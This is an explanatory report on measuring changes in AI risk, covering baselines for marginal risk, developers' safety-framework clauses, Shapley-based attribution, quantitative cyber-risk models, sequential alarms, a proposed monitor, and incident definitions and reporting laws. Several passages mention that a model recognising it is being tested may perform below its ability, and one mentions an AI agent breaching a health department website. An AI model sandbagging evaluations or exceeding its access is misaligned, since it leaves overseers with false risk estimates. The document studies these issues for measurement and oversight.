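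A risk change is the difference between the risk of the same activity at two times, measured in the same way. Only a comparison with the same system at an earlier date gives this directly. The other baselines are alternatives to the system, and an alternative can become more or less risky too. If R is the risk with the system, Q is the risk at the baseline and M is the marginal risk, then between times 1 and 2

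M₂ − M₁ = (R₂ − R₁) − (Q₂ − Q₁).

The change in marginal risk equals the change in risk, R₂ − R₁, only if the baseline risk, Q, stays the same. If the assistant's risk rises by 58 injuries a year while that of a rival's product rises by 60, the assistant's marginal risk against that rival falls by two injuries a year.

Comparing a system with its earlier self works only if the measurement is the same both times. In the trials of biological uplift, the measured effect sometimes fell from one model generation to the next, as it did with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that this may not reflect a real decline in capability. Nobody has standardised the trials, and a model that recognises that it is being tested may perform below its ability.

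### Ten releases that each add 5%

Suppose that, across all of B's customers, 20,000 patients a year consult the assistant while having a heart attack. At the earlier rate of 2 injuries in 400, 100 of them suffer lasting damage. B then releases ten updates, each of which adds 5% to the risk left by the one before. With the same number of patients, the yearly injuries become

100 × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 163.

The risk has risen by about 63%. This is more than the 50% you get by adding up the ten increases, because each one applies to a larger total than the last.

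Suppose also that 120 of these patients would have come to harm if nurses had worked without the assistant. A rival's assistant would have led to 110 injuries at the time of B's first update and 170 at the time of the tenth. B could then report any of these marginal risks:

| Baseline | Injuries at the baseline | Marginal risk after release 1 (105 injuries) | Marginal risk after release 10 (163 injuries) |
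|---|---|---|---|
| Before modern AI: nurses alone | 120 | −15 | +43 |
| AI already available: B's previous release | 100, later 155 | +5 | +8 |
| Competitor's assistant | 110, later 170 | −5 | −7 |
| Same assistant before release 1 | 100 | +5 | +63 |

With every update, B could truthfully say that the risk had grown by only 5% and that its assistant was still safer than the rival's. Comparing the assistant with its original version shows the full increase. Comparing it with the nurses shows that it was safer than the old service at first but became more dangerous at the fourth update, when injuries reached 122.

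B's previous release is also an earlier version of the same system, but comparisons with it never show more than 5%, so the starting date has to stay fixed, as in the earlier example of falling refusal rates. If ten companies had each made one release, the total would have risen just as much, but no single company's records would have contained the whole series.

### The baselines in company policies

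*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 review of AI developers' safety policies, found that developers specify their baselines inconsistently. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the already available models that enable the most risk. Ziosi and colleagues likewise found that developers have no shared baseline, whereas most mature safety-critical industries judge risk against a stable one.

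Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to comparisons with competitors. Microsoft and Amazon compared their models with other available tools, which could include rivals' models. Meta treated a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model. Google DeepMind reserved the right to adjust its security if public models with weaker security had similar capabilities.

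Anthropic and OpenAI wrote clauses that would let them relax safeguards in response to a rival's actions. Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Williams and colleagues quote, the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to act.

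The clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, has stricter conditions. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce the adjustment, and remain more protective than the rival. Even when OpenAI does not invoke the clause, its safety advisers consider the risk from other companies' models when they decide whether its safeguards are sufficient. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so these terms may change.

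Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the current version no longer contains the clause. Anthropic must now publish regular reports on the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It is still allowed to argue that its systems add relatively little to the risk from other developers' AI. If it relies partly on that argument when the industry-wide risk is high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

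Competitors still affect what Anthropic promises to do. Its previous policy committed it to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. It now promises to delay its most capable models, if necessary, only when it has a clear lead or when all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk. Otherwise, it would "strongly consider" a pause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommended that Anthropic reverse this retreat from its earlier commitments on pausing.

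### The case for marginal risk

If an assistant contributes to 100 injuries a year but nurses working alone would have 120 injured patients, withdrawing it would leave 20 more people a year with lasting damage. To decide whether to withdraw the assistant, C therefore needs to know how injuries differ between the alternatives it has, not just how many the assistant contributes to.

That difference is often easier to measure than the total. *MARIA* (2025) proposes comparing an existing process with the AI that would replace it, without calculating the absolute risk of either. This is meant for organisations that do not know how often either gives the right result, which may be because outcomes arrive late, checking them is expensive, or the data is incomplete. C could, for instance, give both versions of the assistant the same symptoms and ask doctors which advice was safer, even if it never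 learned what happened to real patients. Williams and colleagues add that the absolute risk of catastrophes is hard to quantify because such events are rare and depend on their context.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) generally recommends measuring marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. A company would learn little about its own model by counting all cyberattacks. Comparing with a baseline matters less for a danger that AI creates, such as a system that escapes human control. That risk was zero before AI, so the marginal risk against a pre-AI baseline equals the total risk.

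Anthropic applies the argument to competition. If one developer paused to improve safety while others kept going, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument depends on a prediction of how rivals would behave, and Anthropic acknowledges that the situation has not yet arisen. Safeguards also take time and money, as Williams and colleagues point out, so a company has a commercial incentive to accept it.

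### The case against

A comparison that helps C choose between services can mislead B about its own safeguards. Suppose B switches off its emergency filter because it learns that the rival's assistant has none. On the original figures, four times as many wrong answers would reach patients. If the same share led to injury, 400 of B's patients would suffer lasting damage each year instead of 100, and the rival's patients would be no safer. Williams and colleagues make the same point about accidents in general, and it applies here because the harm from bad health advice is likely to grow with the number of people who receive it.

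The case for relaxing a safeguard looks stronger for deliberate misuse, since a poisoner whom B turns away could use the rival's assistant. Williams and colleagues reply that attackers may not know about the less protected product or may find it hard to switch. They also think attackers would probably gain something from using both products, because two models can have complementary strengths.

B would also need to know that the rival's product was equally capable and less well protected. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and they can struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it was still determining whether the model had passed one of the company's thresholds.

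A correctly calculated marginal risk can make a dangerous system look acceptable when other systems already pose the same risk. Suppose five companies each run a system with an independent 20% chance of causing the same disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is 59% with four systems (1 − 0.8⁴) and 67% with all five (1 − 0.8⁵). The fifth company could therefore report a marginal risk of 8 percentage points, although its system alone would carry a 20% risk. If each system had a 1% chance instead, the fifth would still add 0.96 points, so marginal risk is much lower than the system's risk alone only when the total risk is already high.

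Courts have faced a related problem with asbestos. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who breathes it at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mining company could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold them all liable.

Marginal risk can also hide a gradual rise across the industry, as it did with B's ten updates. If every company accepts small increases over what is already available, each model may look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Standards could also collapse quickly if one developer abandoned its safeguards and the others followed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies include in their baseline the systems they expect rivals to release, each might act recklessly because it expects the others to do so. These are arguments about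 incentives, and Williams and colleagues give no example of a company that has relaxed its safeguards for this reason.

Comparison with existing products does not have to lower standards. GAMAB, a principle in European transport regulation named from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. All ten of B's updates would have failed that test against the version before. Comparison can lower standards when it repeatedly allows small increases in risk or uses a poor product as the baseline.

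### Two baselines, absolute figures and a ceiling

One remedy is to report risk against both a pre-AI and a post-AI baseline. B would have to publish +43 alongside +8 for its tenth release, so readers could no longer mistake a small marginal risk for a small total risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least make clear which baseline they are using. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic's risk reports assess both overall and marginal risk. Reporting both figures answers the objection that marginal risk hides the total, but it does not prevent collective harm, because a company could publish them and release the product anyway.

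Companies can also report absolute increases alongside relative ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that the same percentage increase means far more deaths from heart attacks than from shark attacks. For B, a 5% increase meant five more injuries at the first update and eight at the tenth. Absolute figures show how much harm a percentage represents, but they show the accumulated increase only if somebody adds them up from a fixed starting point.

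A ceiling on total risk could have stopped B's updates, which neither kind of reporting would have done. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that companies define the maximum risk they will accept, expressed as the probability and severity of harm. If B had set its ceiling at 120 injuries, the number expected with nurses alone, it could have released three updates. The fourth would have led to 122 injuries, so B would have had to make the assistant safer before releasing it. *CENTRY* (2026) goes into more detail with a "risk budget" that limits how much risk each component of a system may contribute. A could also use such a budget to determine how much risk a new model may add to B's assistant.

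A ceiling works only if somebody can estimate the total and enforce the limit. For rare catastrophes, the estimate may be too uncertain to show whether a company has exceeded its ceiling. If companies set their own limits, ten of them could each stay within their limit and together still cause too much harm. Nobody could add up the existing limits either, because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, companies define their risk tiers and thresholds differently. Preventing collective harm would therefore require a shared ceiling and a body, such as a regulator, that can enforce it.

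That regulator would still need to consider marginal risk. Suppose it sets the ceiling at 120 injuries a year, but every clinic already uses the rival's assistant, which leads to 170. A new product that led to 130 would be over the ceiling, yet replacing the rival's assistant with it would spare 40 patients a year. Refusing every product above the ceiling would keep the more dangerous one in use. The regulator could instead admit products that reduce injuries and keep requiring improvements until injuries fall below 120.

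## Calculating a change in risk and attributing it to the parties

A regulator that wants injuries to fall below a ceiling has to calculate how many to expect at each date. The working formula multiplies three quantities:

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of exposures in a period, P is the probability of harm per exposure, and h is the average severity of a harm. This is the expected loss defined earlier, split into factors that people can estimate separately. The risk change between two dates is

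N₂P₂h₂ − N₁P₁h₁.

### One change and two reports

In January, patients have 100,000 consultations with the clinics' assistant, and each carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a lasting injury. By June, C has expanded the service to 300,000 consultations a month, and A's update to the model has halved the chance of injury. Every injury counts equally here, so h is one injury.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
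| Consultations (N) | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Chance of injury per consultation (P) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Expected injuries in the month | 10 | 15 |

A reports that risk has halved, and C reports that it has risen by half. Both are right, because A means the risk per consultation and C means the risk per month. A patient deciding whether to use the assistant needs the risk per consultation, while a regulator with a ceiling on injuries needs the risk per month.

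P is an average over very different patients, so it can change even if the model does not. Suppose the 200,000 extra consultations were all for minor complaints, with a 1 in 40,000 chance of injury, while the original 100,000 stayed as dangerous as before. C would expect 10 injuries from the original group and five from the new one. The total is again 15 injuries, or 1 in 20,000 consultations, but this time A's update has had no effect. To tell the two cases apart, C has to calculate N × P × h for each group of patients and add the results.

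### Dividing the change between A and C

Suppose C has confirmed that the update halved the chance of injury. Together, the update and the expansion added five injuries a month. How much of that increase an analyst attributes to each depends on which change the analyst calculates first. If the update comes first, injuries fall from 10 to 5, and the expansion then raises them to 15. If the expansion comes first, injuries rise from 10 to 30, and the update then lowers them to 15.

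| Order | Effect of the update | Effect of the expansion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update first | −5 | +10 | +5 |
| Expansion first | −15 | +20 | +5 |
| Average of both | −10 | +15 | +5 |

The orders give different results because a safer model prevents more injuries when more people use it. Neither A nor C produces that extra benefit alone, so better data would not settle who should get the credit. A would prefer to put the expansion first, which credits its update with preventing 15 injuries. C would prefer to put the update first, which attributes only 10 injuries to the expansion.

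Following the order in which the changes actually happened would reward A for delaying its update. A would get credit for preventing five injuries a month if it released the update before the expansion, but 15 if it waited until afterwards, even though patients would have suffered more injuries in the meantime.

Averaging the two orders avoids this problem. With severity constant, the averaged effects are

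effect of the update = (P₂ − P₁) × (N₁ + N₂)/2 × h

effect of the expansion = (N₂ − N₁) × (P₁ + P₂)/2 × h.

The average over all possible orders is called the Shapley value, after the economist Lloyd Shapley. It gives equal credit to factors that contribute equally, and the credits always add up to the total.

Even so, the averaged result depends on how finely the parties divide the factors. C could describe its expansion as two changes, a doubling in the number of patients and a 50% increase in how often each patient consults the assistant. Averaging over the six possible orders of the three changes would then credit the update with preventing about 9.6 injuries instead of 10, although the update is the same.

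*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by calculating Shapley values on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, tripling the use contributes log 3 and halving the danger contributes log ½, regardless of the order of the changes or how finely C divides its own part. If A and C shared out the five extra injuries in proportion to these logarithms, the update's share would be about −8.5 and the expansion's about +13.5. This is a fourth defensible answer, so A and C should agree on a rule, including the factors, the scale and the two dates, before they know which of them would benefit.

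No such rule identifies causes. If patients came because A's update made the assistant faster, A is partly responsible for the expansion. If C's nurses began checking more answers in the same months, C is partly responsible for the lower chance of injury. A and C could investigate whether the nurses contributed by running the old model silently alongside the new one, as the hospitals did with the old sepsis program. C may also deserve less blame than its share of the increase implies, since its expansion may have replaced a service that injured more people.

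### Building an estimate from parts

C can estimate P from its records because injuries do occur. For an attack that uses a model nobody has released yet, analysts have to build the estimate from parts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* does this in six steps:

1. *Choose scenarios.* Analysts combine types of attacker, target and method. For cyberattacks this gave 560 combinations, from which they kept a small set that was plausible and representative.
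2. *Break each scenario into quantities.* These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack. The first two multiply to N, the third gives P, and the fourth is h.
3. *Estimate the baseline.* Historical rates, case studies and expert reviewers supply values for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
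4. *Choose key risk indicators.* These are mostly benchmarks. A suitable one is relevant to the step in question, has the research community's acceptance, and is hard enough that the best models still score well below the maximum.
5. *Ask experts how AI changes each quantity.* A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if a given benchmark task were the hardest its model could reliably solve. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers and may revise them.
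6. *Simulate the total.* A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's ranges and calculates the annual damage. Many repetitions give a distribution, from which analysts can read the chance that damage will exceed a particular sum.

When an attacker must complete every step, the probability of success is the product of the steps' probabilities. When an attacker has two independent alternatives, the probability that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). For example, if deceiving an employee works 30% of the time and exploiting a software flaw works 20% of the time, an attacker who tries both gets in 44% of the time.

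The researchers tested whether their expert review could catch bad baseline figures. They sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons, and the expert objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer.

The method has three weaknesses that tend to make its totals too low. First, it does not model the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success, although easier attacks probably attract more people. Suppose two cases are equally likely: 100 attackers who succeed 10% of the time, or 300 who succeed 30% of the time. Multiplying the averages gives 40 successes, but the expected number is 50. Second, the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average, so the simulation probably understates risks in which a few extreme events cause most of the damage. The researchers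 recommend modelling those risks separately. Third, if a model performs below its ability in tests, every estimate that relies on the scores will be too low.

The researchers designed these steps for misuse and loss of control and do not claim that the method works for slower, more diffuse harms. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes an approach closer to the clinics' situation, in which AI takes over some stages of an ordinary process. Its example is a logistics company that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. An analyst gives each stage a probability distribution of losses, specifies how problems in one stage affect the others, and simulates the process with and without AI at each stage.

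Companies seldom have enough data on AI failures for this, so Perrier borrows a "lookalike" distribution from something similar, such as older warehouse machinery, and adds a small probability of an extreme failure. That addition is a guess, and it can account for most of the expected loss. If routine losses average €100 and the analyst adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing €1 million, the guess accounts for more than 90%. Perrier would revise it as real data arrive.

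### Nine models of cybercrime

Murray and colleagues applied the six steps to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine took part, and they assessed only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Each expert had to make 50 estimates per round for that scenario alone. For the full set of scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed to answer as five different specialists.

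In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in late 2025 raised the expected annual damage. The estimates were higher still for a future AI able to complete every task in the two benchmarks used as indicators. In some scenarios AI mainly brought in more attackers, while in others it mainly improved their chances of success or increased the damage per attack.

Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The language model's rationale was that current AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But its estimates also had narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages. Some of the fall came from this change in measurement, so the comparison does not meet the definition of a risk change.

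In the ransomware scenario with human estimates, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied, so the model's and the experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and this difference alone would justify that advice.

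The indicators also become less useful as models improve. For Cybench, one of the two benchmarks, the best result used in the autumn 2025 estimates was 55% of the tasks. By July 2026, leading models were solving about 93%, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* excluded the benchmark because it could no longer distinguish between them. Anyone who wanted to repeat the 2025 estimates for newer models would need a new indicator and would have to show that the old and new estimates were comparable.

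### Converting company thresholds into expected harm

For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's threshold refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale", and OpenAI's describes what a model can do. Anthropic had no cyberattack threshold when *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* was published. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* tries to translate such thresholds into expected harm per year.

They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, and they divided this sum among ten types of attack. For phishing, they assumed 80 million attempts a year without AI. They then assumed that AI adds 20% more attempts, that 12% of the added attempts succeed, and that each success costs $10,000:

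0.20 × 80,000,000 × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion.

The same calculation for all ten types gave $67.9 billion a year in additional harm from a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, if the public could use it over the internet.

The result is sensitive to inputs that the researchers call illustrative. The phishing calculation counts only added attempts. If existing criminals' success rate also rose from the assumed 10% to 12%, phishing alone would add $35.2 billion. The model's measured ability has less influence than a reader might expect, since about $49.9 billion of the total would remain even if the model had failed every run of the main hacking test. For one type of attack, the test results imply a 60% chance of success, while multiplying experts' estimates for the separate steps gives 8.4%. The paper reports this sevenfold difference as unresolved. It also leaves out defenders'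 use of AI, which could lower the total considerably.

The researchers therefore make a firm claim only about the comparison with $1 billion, a figure from California's legal definition of catastrophic risk. The true value of the $500 billion estimate could be as low as $100 billion, but public access would still add $13.6 billion. The comparison is only a rough guide to scale, because the law refers to a single incident and most of the $67.9 billion comes from many small crimes. Auditors can still use it to set a target. Access controls would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows to bring the harm below $1 billion.

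As a common minimum standard, the paper proposes a simpler rule that would require a company to add safeguards once its model completes any run of a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, with a fixed computing budget and number of attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed two of ten runs and Mythos Preview completed six. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%, so the rule depends only on whether the rate is above zero. Outside testers could check whether any company's model has crossed this threshold, although it measures capability rather than risk.

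The researchers also tried to apply the formula to biological weapons but could not calculate a number. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in modern times that N is close to zero, nobody has observed P for a complete attack, and h is hypothetical. Analysts can correct a bad cyber estimate when crime figures arrive, but they have no such figures for biology. The available tests mostly measure knowledge, but an attack would also require physical work and practical skill. If attackers would already almost always succeed at the planning stage, better planning advice adds little to the product of all the stages, however high a model scores. Instead of giving a total, the paper lists the missing evidence, above all expert estimates for the practical stages.

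For AI that automates AI research, the researchers dropped expected harm and instead proposed a threshold for the speed of progress. A model would cross it by making AI advance at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months. That would produce 15 months of progress in three months, or 12 months more than expected. Anthropic's threshold, progress at twice the earlier rate for a year, also comes to 12 extra months. Such a threshold measures a change directly, but how much more dangerous that change makes the world is still an open question.

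### Alarms and continuous estimates

C also needs to know between assessments whether errors are becoming more common. If it ran an ordinary statistical test every month with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm over a year, even if the error rate stayed the same.

Sequential tests let C look at the data as often as it likes. Suppose nurses check a random sample of answers, and C accepts a 1% rate of dangerous answers but wants to catch a rise to 2%. C keeps a running score that starts at 1. A dangerous answer is twice as likely at the higher rate, so each one doubles the score. Each acceptable answer multiplies the score by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. C raises the alarm if the score reaches 20.

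Ten dangerous answers among the first 500 would bring the score to about 7, and 12 would bring it to about 29. If the true rate stays at 1%, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how long C continues. If the true rate is 2% from the start, the alarm goes off after roughly 800 checked answers on average.

A rise in rare injuries takes much longer to detect. The same method needs about 155,000 consultations to detect a rise from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000. At its June volume, C could do this in about two weeks if it learned of every injury immediately, but a small clinic with 5,000 consultations a month would need more than two and a half years. After a long period without trouble, the score is also so close to zero that a new problem takes a long time to raise it. Monitors therefore often restart the score and accept an occasional false alarm.

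*CENTRY* describes newer versions of these alarms. One combines a few verified labels with many machine-generated ones, so that people have to check fewer cases. These alarms do not show which part of the system caused the rise, but *CENTRY* proposes a way to identify it.

The proposed monitor treats the AI system as a black box. It predicts the system's next exchange with its surroundings and measures how far the real exchange differs from the prediction. It uses these differences to infer three hidden levels of risk, one each for the training data, the hardware and the model. It compares each level with a budget and can restrict the component that appears responsible.

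This design assumes that the monitor has access to everything the system receives and does, that the hidden risks change more slowly than the conversations, and that the monitor can intervene. In the clinic example, C would have to share its patients' conversations, and A would have to let an outside program restrict its model.

The paper proves many guarantees, each under further conditions. One limit on the time to detect a change requires knowing in advance how the risk will behave after the change. Another result is that about 40 independent observations are enough to identify, with 95% confidence, which of two components caused a shift, if the shift is as large as the random noise in one observation. If the shift is a tenth of that size, about 4,000 are enough. Real conversations often depend on one another, so the monitor would probably need more.

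*CENTRY* divides risk among three components (data, hardware and the model), which do not correspond to the parties. C's expansion from 100,000 to 300,000 consultations changes none of these components, so the monitor could misattribute the resulting injuries to one of them. The paper allows for extra components, such as the setting in which people use the system, and describes its three-part version as a first approximation. Its stated contributions are a design, mathematical proofs and an illustrative example. They do not include a trial on a deployed system, so the paper is not yet evidence that continuous attribution works in practice.

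### What a clean record can prove

Suppose C observes 60,000 independent consultations without a single injury. If the true chance of injury were p, the probability of such a clean record would be

(1 − p)^60,000.

This equals 5% when p is about 1 in 20,000. At 95% confidence, C can therefore rule out rates above about 1 in 20,000, but not lower rates. In general, n consultations without an injury rule out rates above roughly 3/n. To show that the rate was below 1 in 100,000, C would need about 300,000 consultations without an injury.

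A rate of 1 in 20,000 would still mean 15 injuries a month at C's June volume, so regular injuries can follow a trial that had none once many people use the product. The calculation also assumes that C would hear of every injury. If it hears of only half, 60,000 consultations with no reported injuries rule out only rates above 1 in 10,000, which was the rate before A's update. Independence between consultations is a strong assumption too. If all 60,000 took place in summer, they are weak evidence of how the assistant will handle a winter epidemic.

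Aviation has a far stricter requirement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* cites a US rule that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Proving this directly would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure, so engineers have to calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts.

C could do something similar. If 300 test consultations produce no dangerous answer, C can rule out rates of dangerous answers above 1 in 100. If nurses and filters then catch all of 600 dangerous answers from wider testing, C can rule out miss rates above 1 in 200. Multiplying the two limits gives 1 in 20,000, with a combined confidence of at least 90%, and takes 900 cases instead of 60,000. But the 600 answers must resemble the model's real mistakes. Otherwise C could repeat the error in the earlier example, where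 a filter that worked on typical chest pain missed most of the unusual cases.

### The charge of false precision

Critics can object that such calculations make guesses look like measurements. In *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026) calculate a score of 2,563,283 for a warehouse robot. They multiply five numbers that describe the threat and its consequences, divide by the effectiveness of the safeguards, and add a penalty for poor oversight. They explain that the score is only for comparisons and does not correspond to money or physical damage, but a manager who saw the seven-digit score in a report could easily miss that explanation.

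Rounding the score to 2.6 million would make it look less exact but would not improve the inputs. Rounding the $67.9 billion for cybercrime would not help either, since changing only the estimate of existing damage could make it $13.6 billion or $135.8 billion. A precise total can also lead people to argue about the total and stop examining the assumptions behind it.

Defenders of numerical estimates reply that it is an advantage that numbers can be proved wrong. If an analyst predicts that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime, almost any outcome fits. If the analyst predicts a tenfold increase and losses stay flat, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* would treat that as strong evidence against the model. Murray and colleagues add that experts who publish their numbers can see exactly where they disagree. A and C could reconcile "halved" with "rose by half" only because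 someone had written down N and P.

This reply is convincing where harms are frequent enough to count. It is weaker for cybercrime, because AI models and criminals' methods change at the same time, so it is hard to tell what caused a rise in losses. It hardly works for biological attacks, because there are no past attacks to compare a prediction with.

Analysts can answer much of the objection by publishing each factor with its source and a range, and by giving no total when they have no evidence for one of the factors. If C were to count 15 injuries in 300,000 consultations, for example, it should report a chance of injury between about 1 in 36,000 and 1 in 12,000, because any true chance in that range could plausibly produce 15 injuries.

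## Counting incidents and turning counts into rates

Before C can report 15 injuries in 300,000 consultations, it has to decide which events to count. If another clinic network counts different events, the two figures will not be comparable, however carefully each keeps its records.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) proposes definitions for use across countries, drawn up after a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws.

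- An *AI incident* is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment.
- A *serious AI incident* involves a death or a serious form of one of these harms.
- An *AI hazard* is an event, circumstance or series of events that could plausibly lead to an AI incident.
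- A *near miss* is an event that could have led to an incident and did not. The OECD counts near misses as AI hazards.

The OECD uses "hazard" more broadly than Guide 51 does. Its term also covers events, such as a single dangerous answer. "Hazard event" is a clearer name for these.

The word "indirectly" makes the definition of an incident broad. The case of the woman who waited until morning with a heart attack counts as a serious AI incident, even though she could have ignored the advice. Psychological harm, financial loss and damage to a person's reputation count too.

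Some harms are still hard to classify. Suppose the assistant wrongly recommends a €15 remedy to 6,000 patients. Nobody loses enough to complain, but together they lose €90,000. Perset and Aranda accept that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one, but they set no threshold and leave each jurisdiction to decide what counts as serious. It is also unclear whether C should record one incident or 6,000. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news reports, has a single entry for a case in which more than 8,000 users were reportedly wrongly banned from Discord, a messaging service. C could avoid the problem by recording one incident and the number of people affected.

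Other harms appear late. If the assistant calls a changing mole harmless in 2026 and a doctor finds advanced skin cancer in 2029, the advice counts as a hazard event until 2029, when it becomes an incident. To measure how dangerous the 2026 version was, C should add the incident to the 2026 figure. But that figure will keep rising for years, and the most recent years will always look safer than they were. Public records have the same delay. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) includes a stroke during surgery in May 2023 among its new incidents for mid-2026. An AI navigation system allegedly contributed to the stroke.

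A dangerous answer that a nurse overrules is a near miss. Near misses are useful to count because they are more common than injuries, but they can rise while injuries fall. Suppose the assistant gives 20 dangerous answers a month, and a patient is injured each time nurses fail to catch one. If nurses catch 10 in January and 16 in June, injuries fall from 10 to 4 even though near misses rise. C therefore has to count both near misses and injuries. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines reporting in nine safety-critical industries, treats near-miss reporting as a design choice, along with mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels.

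### What the law requires companies to report

Laws generally require reports of a much smaller set of events. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) is the table's source for who must report. The deadlines come from the AI Act as adopted in 2024, California's SB 53 and, for New York, *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast |
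|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents | National authorities | Within 15 days of learning of the incident; 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
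| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Such developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Similar events | The state | 72 hours |

If the assistant is a high-risk system, the woman's permanent heart damage would be reportable in the EU once the duty applies. It would not be reportable in California or New York, because one injury from mistaken advice is far short of a catastrophe. A dangerous answer that a nurse caught would not be a serious incident under the AI Act, which requires actual harm. It is unclear whether the 6,000 small losses would count as one, because the Act's definition has no rule for adding them together.

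These laws will not produce a public count of AI harm either. Mengesha and colleagues note that reports under the AI Act go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them, and that the two American laws do not require public disclosure. The AI Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, but it does not specify how to analyse the data.

More countries may introduce such duties. In November 2026 Australia announced an AI regulator that would require rapid incident reports. According to the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the announcement came after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website in June.

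### Three public records of AI incidents

Without official figures, researchers rely mainly on the news. The AI Incident Database gives each incident a number and attaches the reports about it. Editors choose what to look for, and they often add old events. By the end of July 2026, the incident numbers had reached 1618.

*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the OECD's automated process. First, a service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model removes events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the articles, and the majority label prevails. Another model compares new events with existing ones to find duplicates. The monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards when its newest entry was dated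 10 November 2026.

MIT's tracker takes its cases from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to classify them by cause, type of risk, severity and legal category. MIT reports that the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and that generators of images, voices and video now account for about half of all reported incidents. The share caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell, but the total number of incidents grew, so the number of such failures could still have risen.

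### Why a rising count need not mean rising risk

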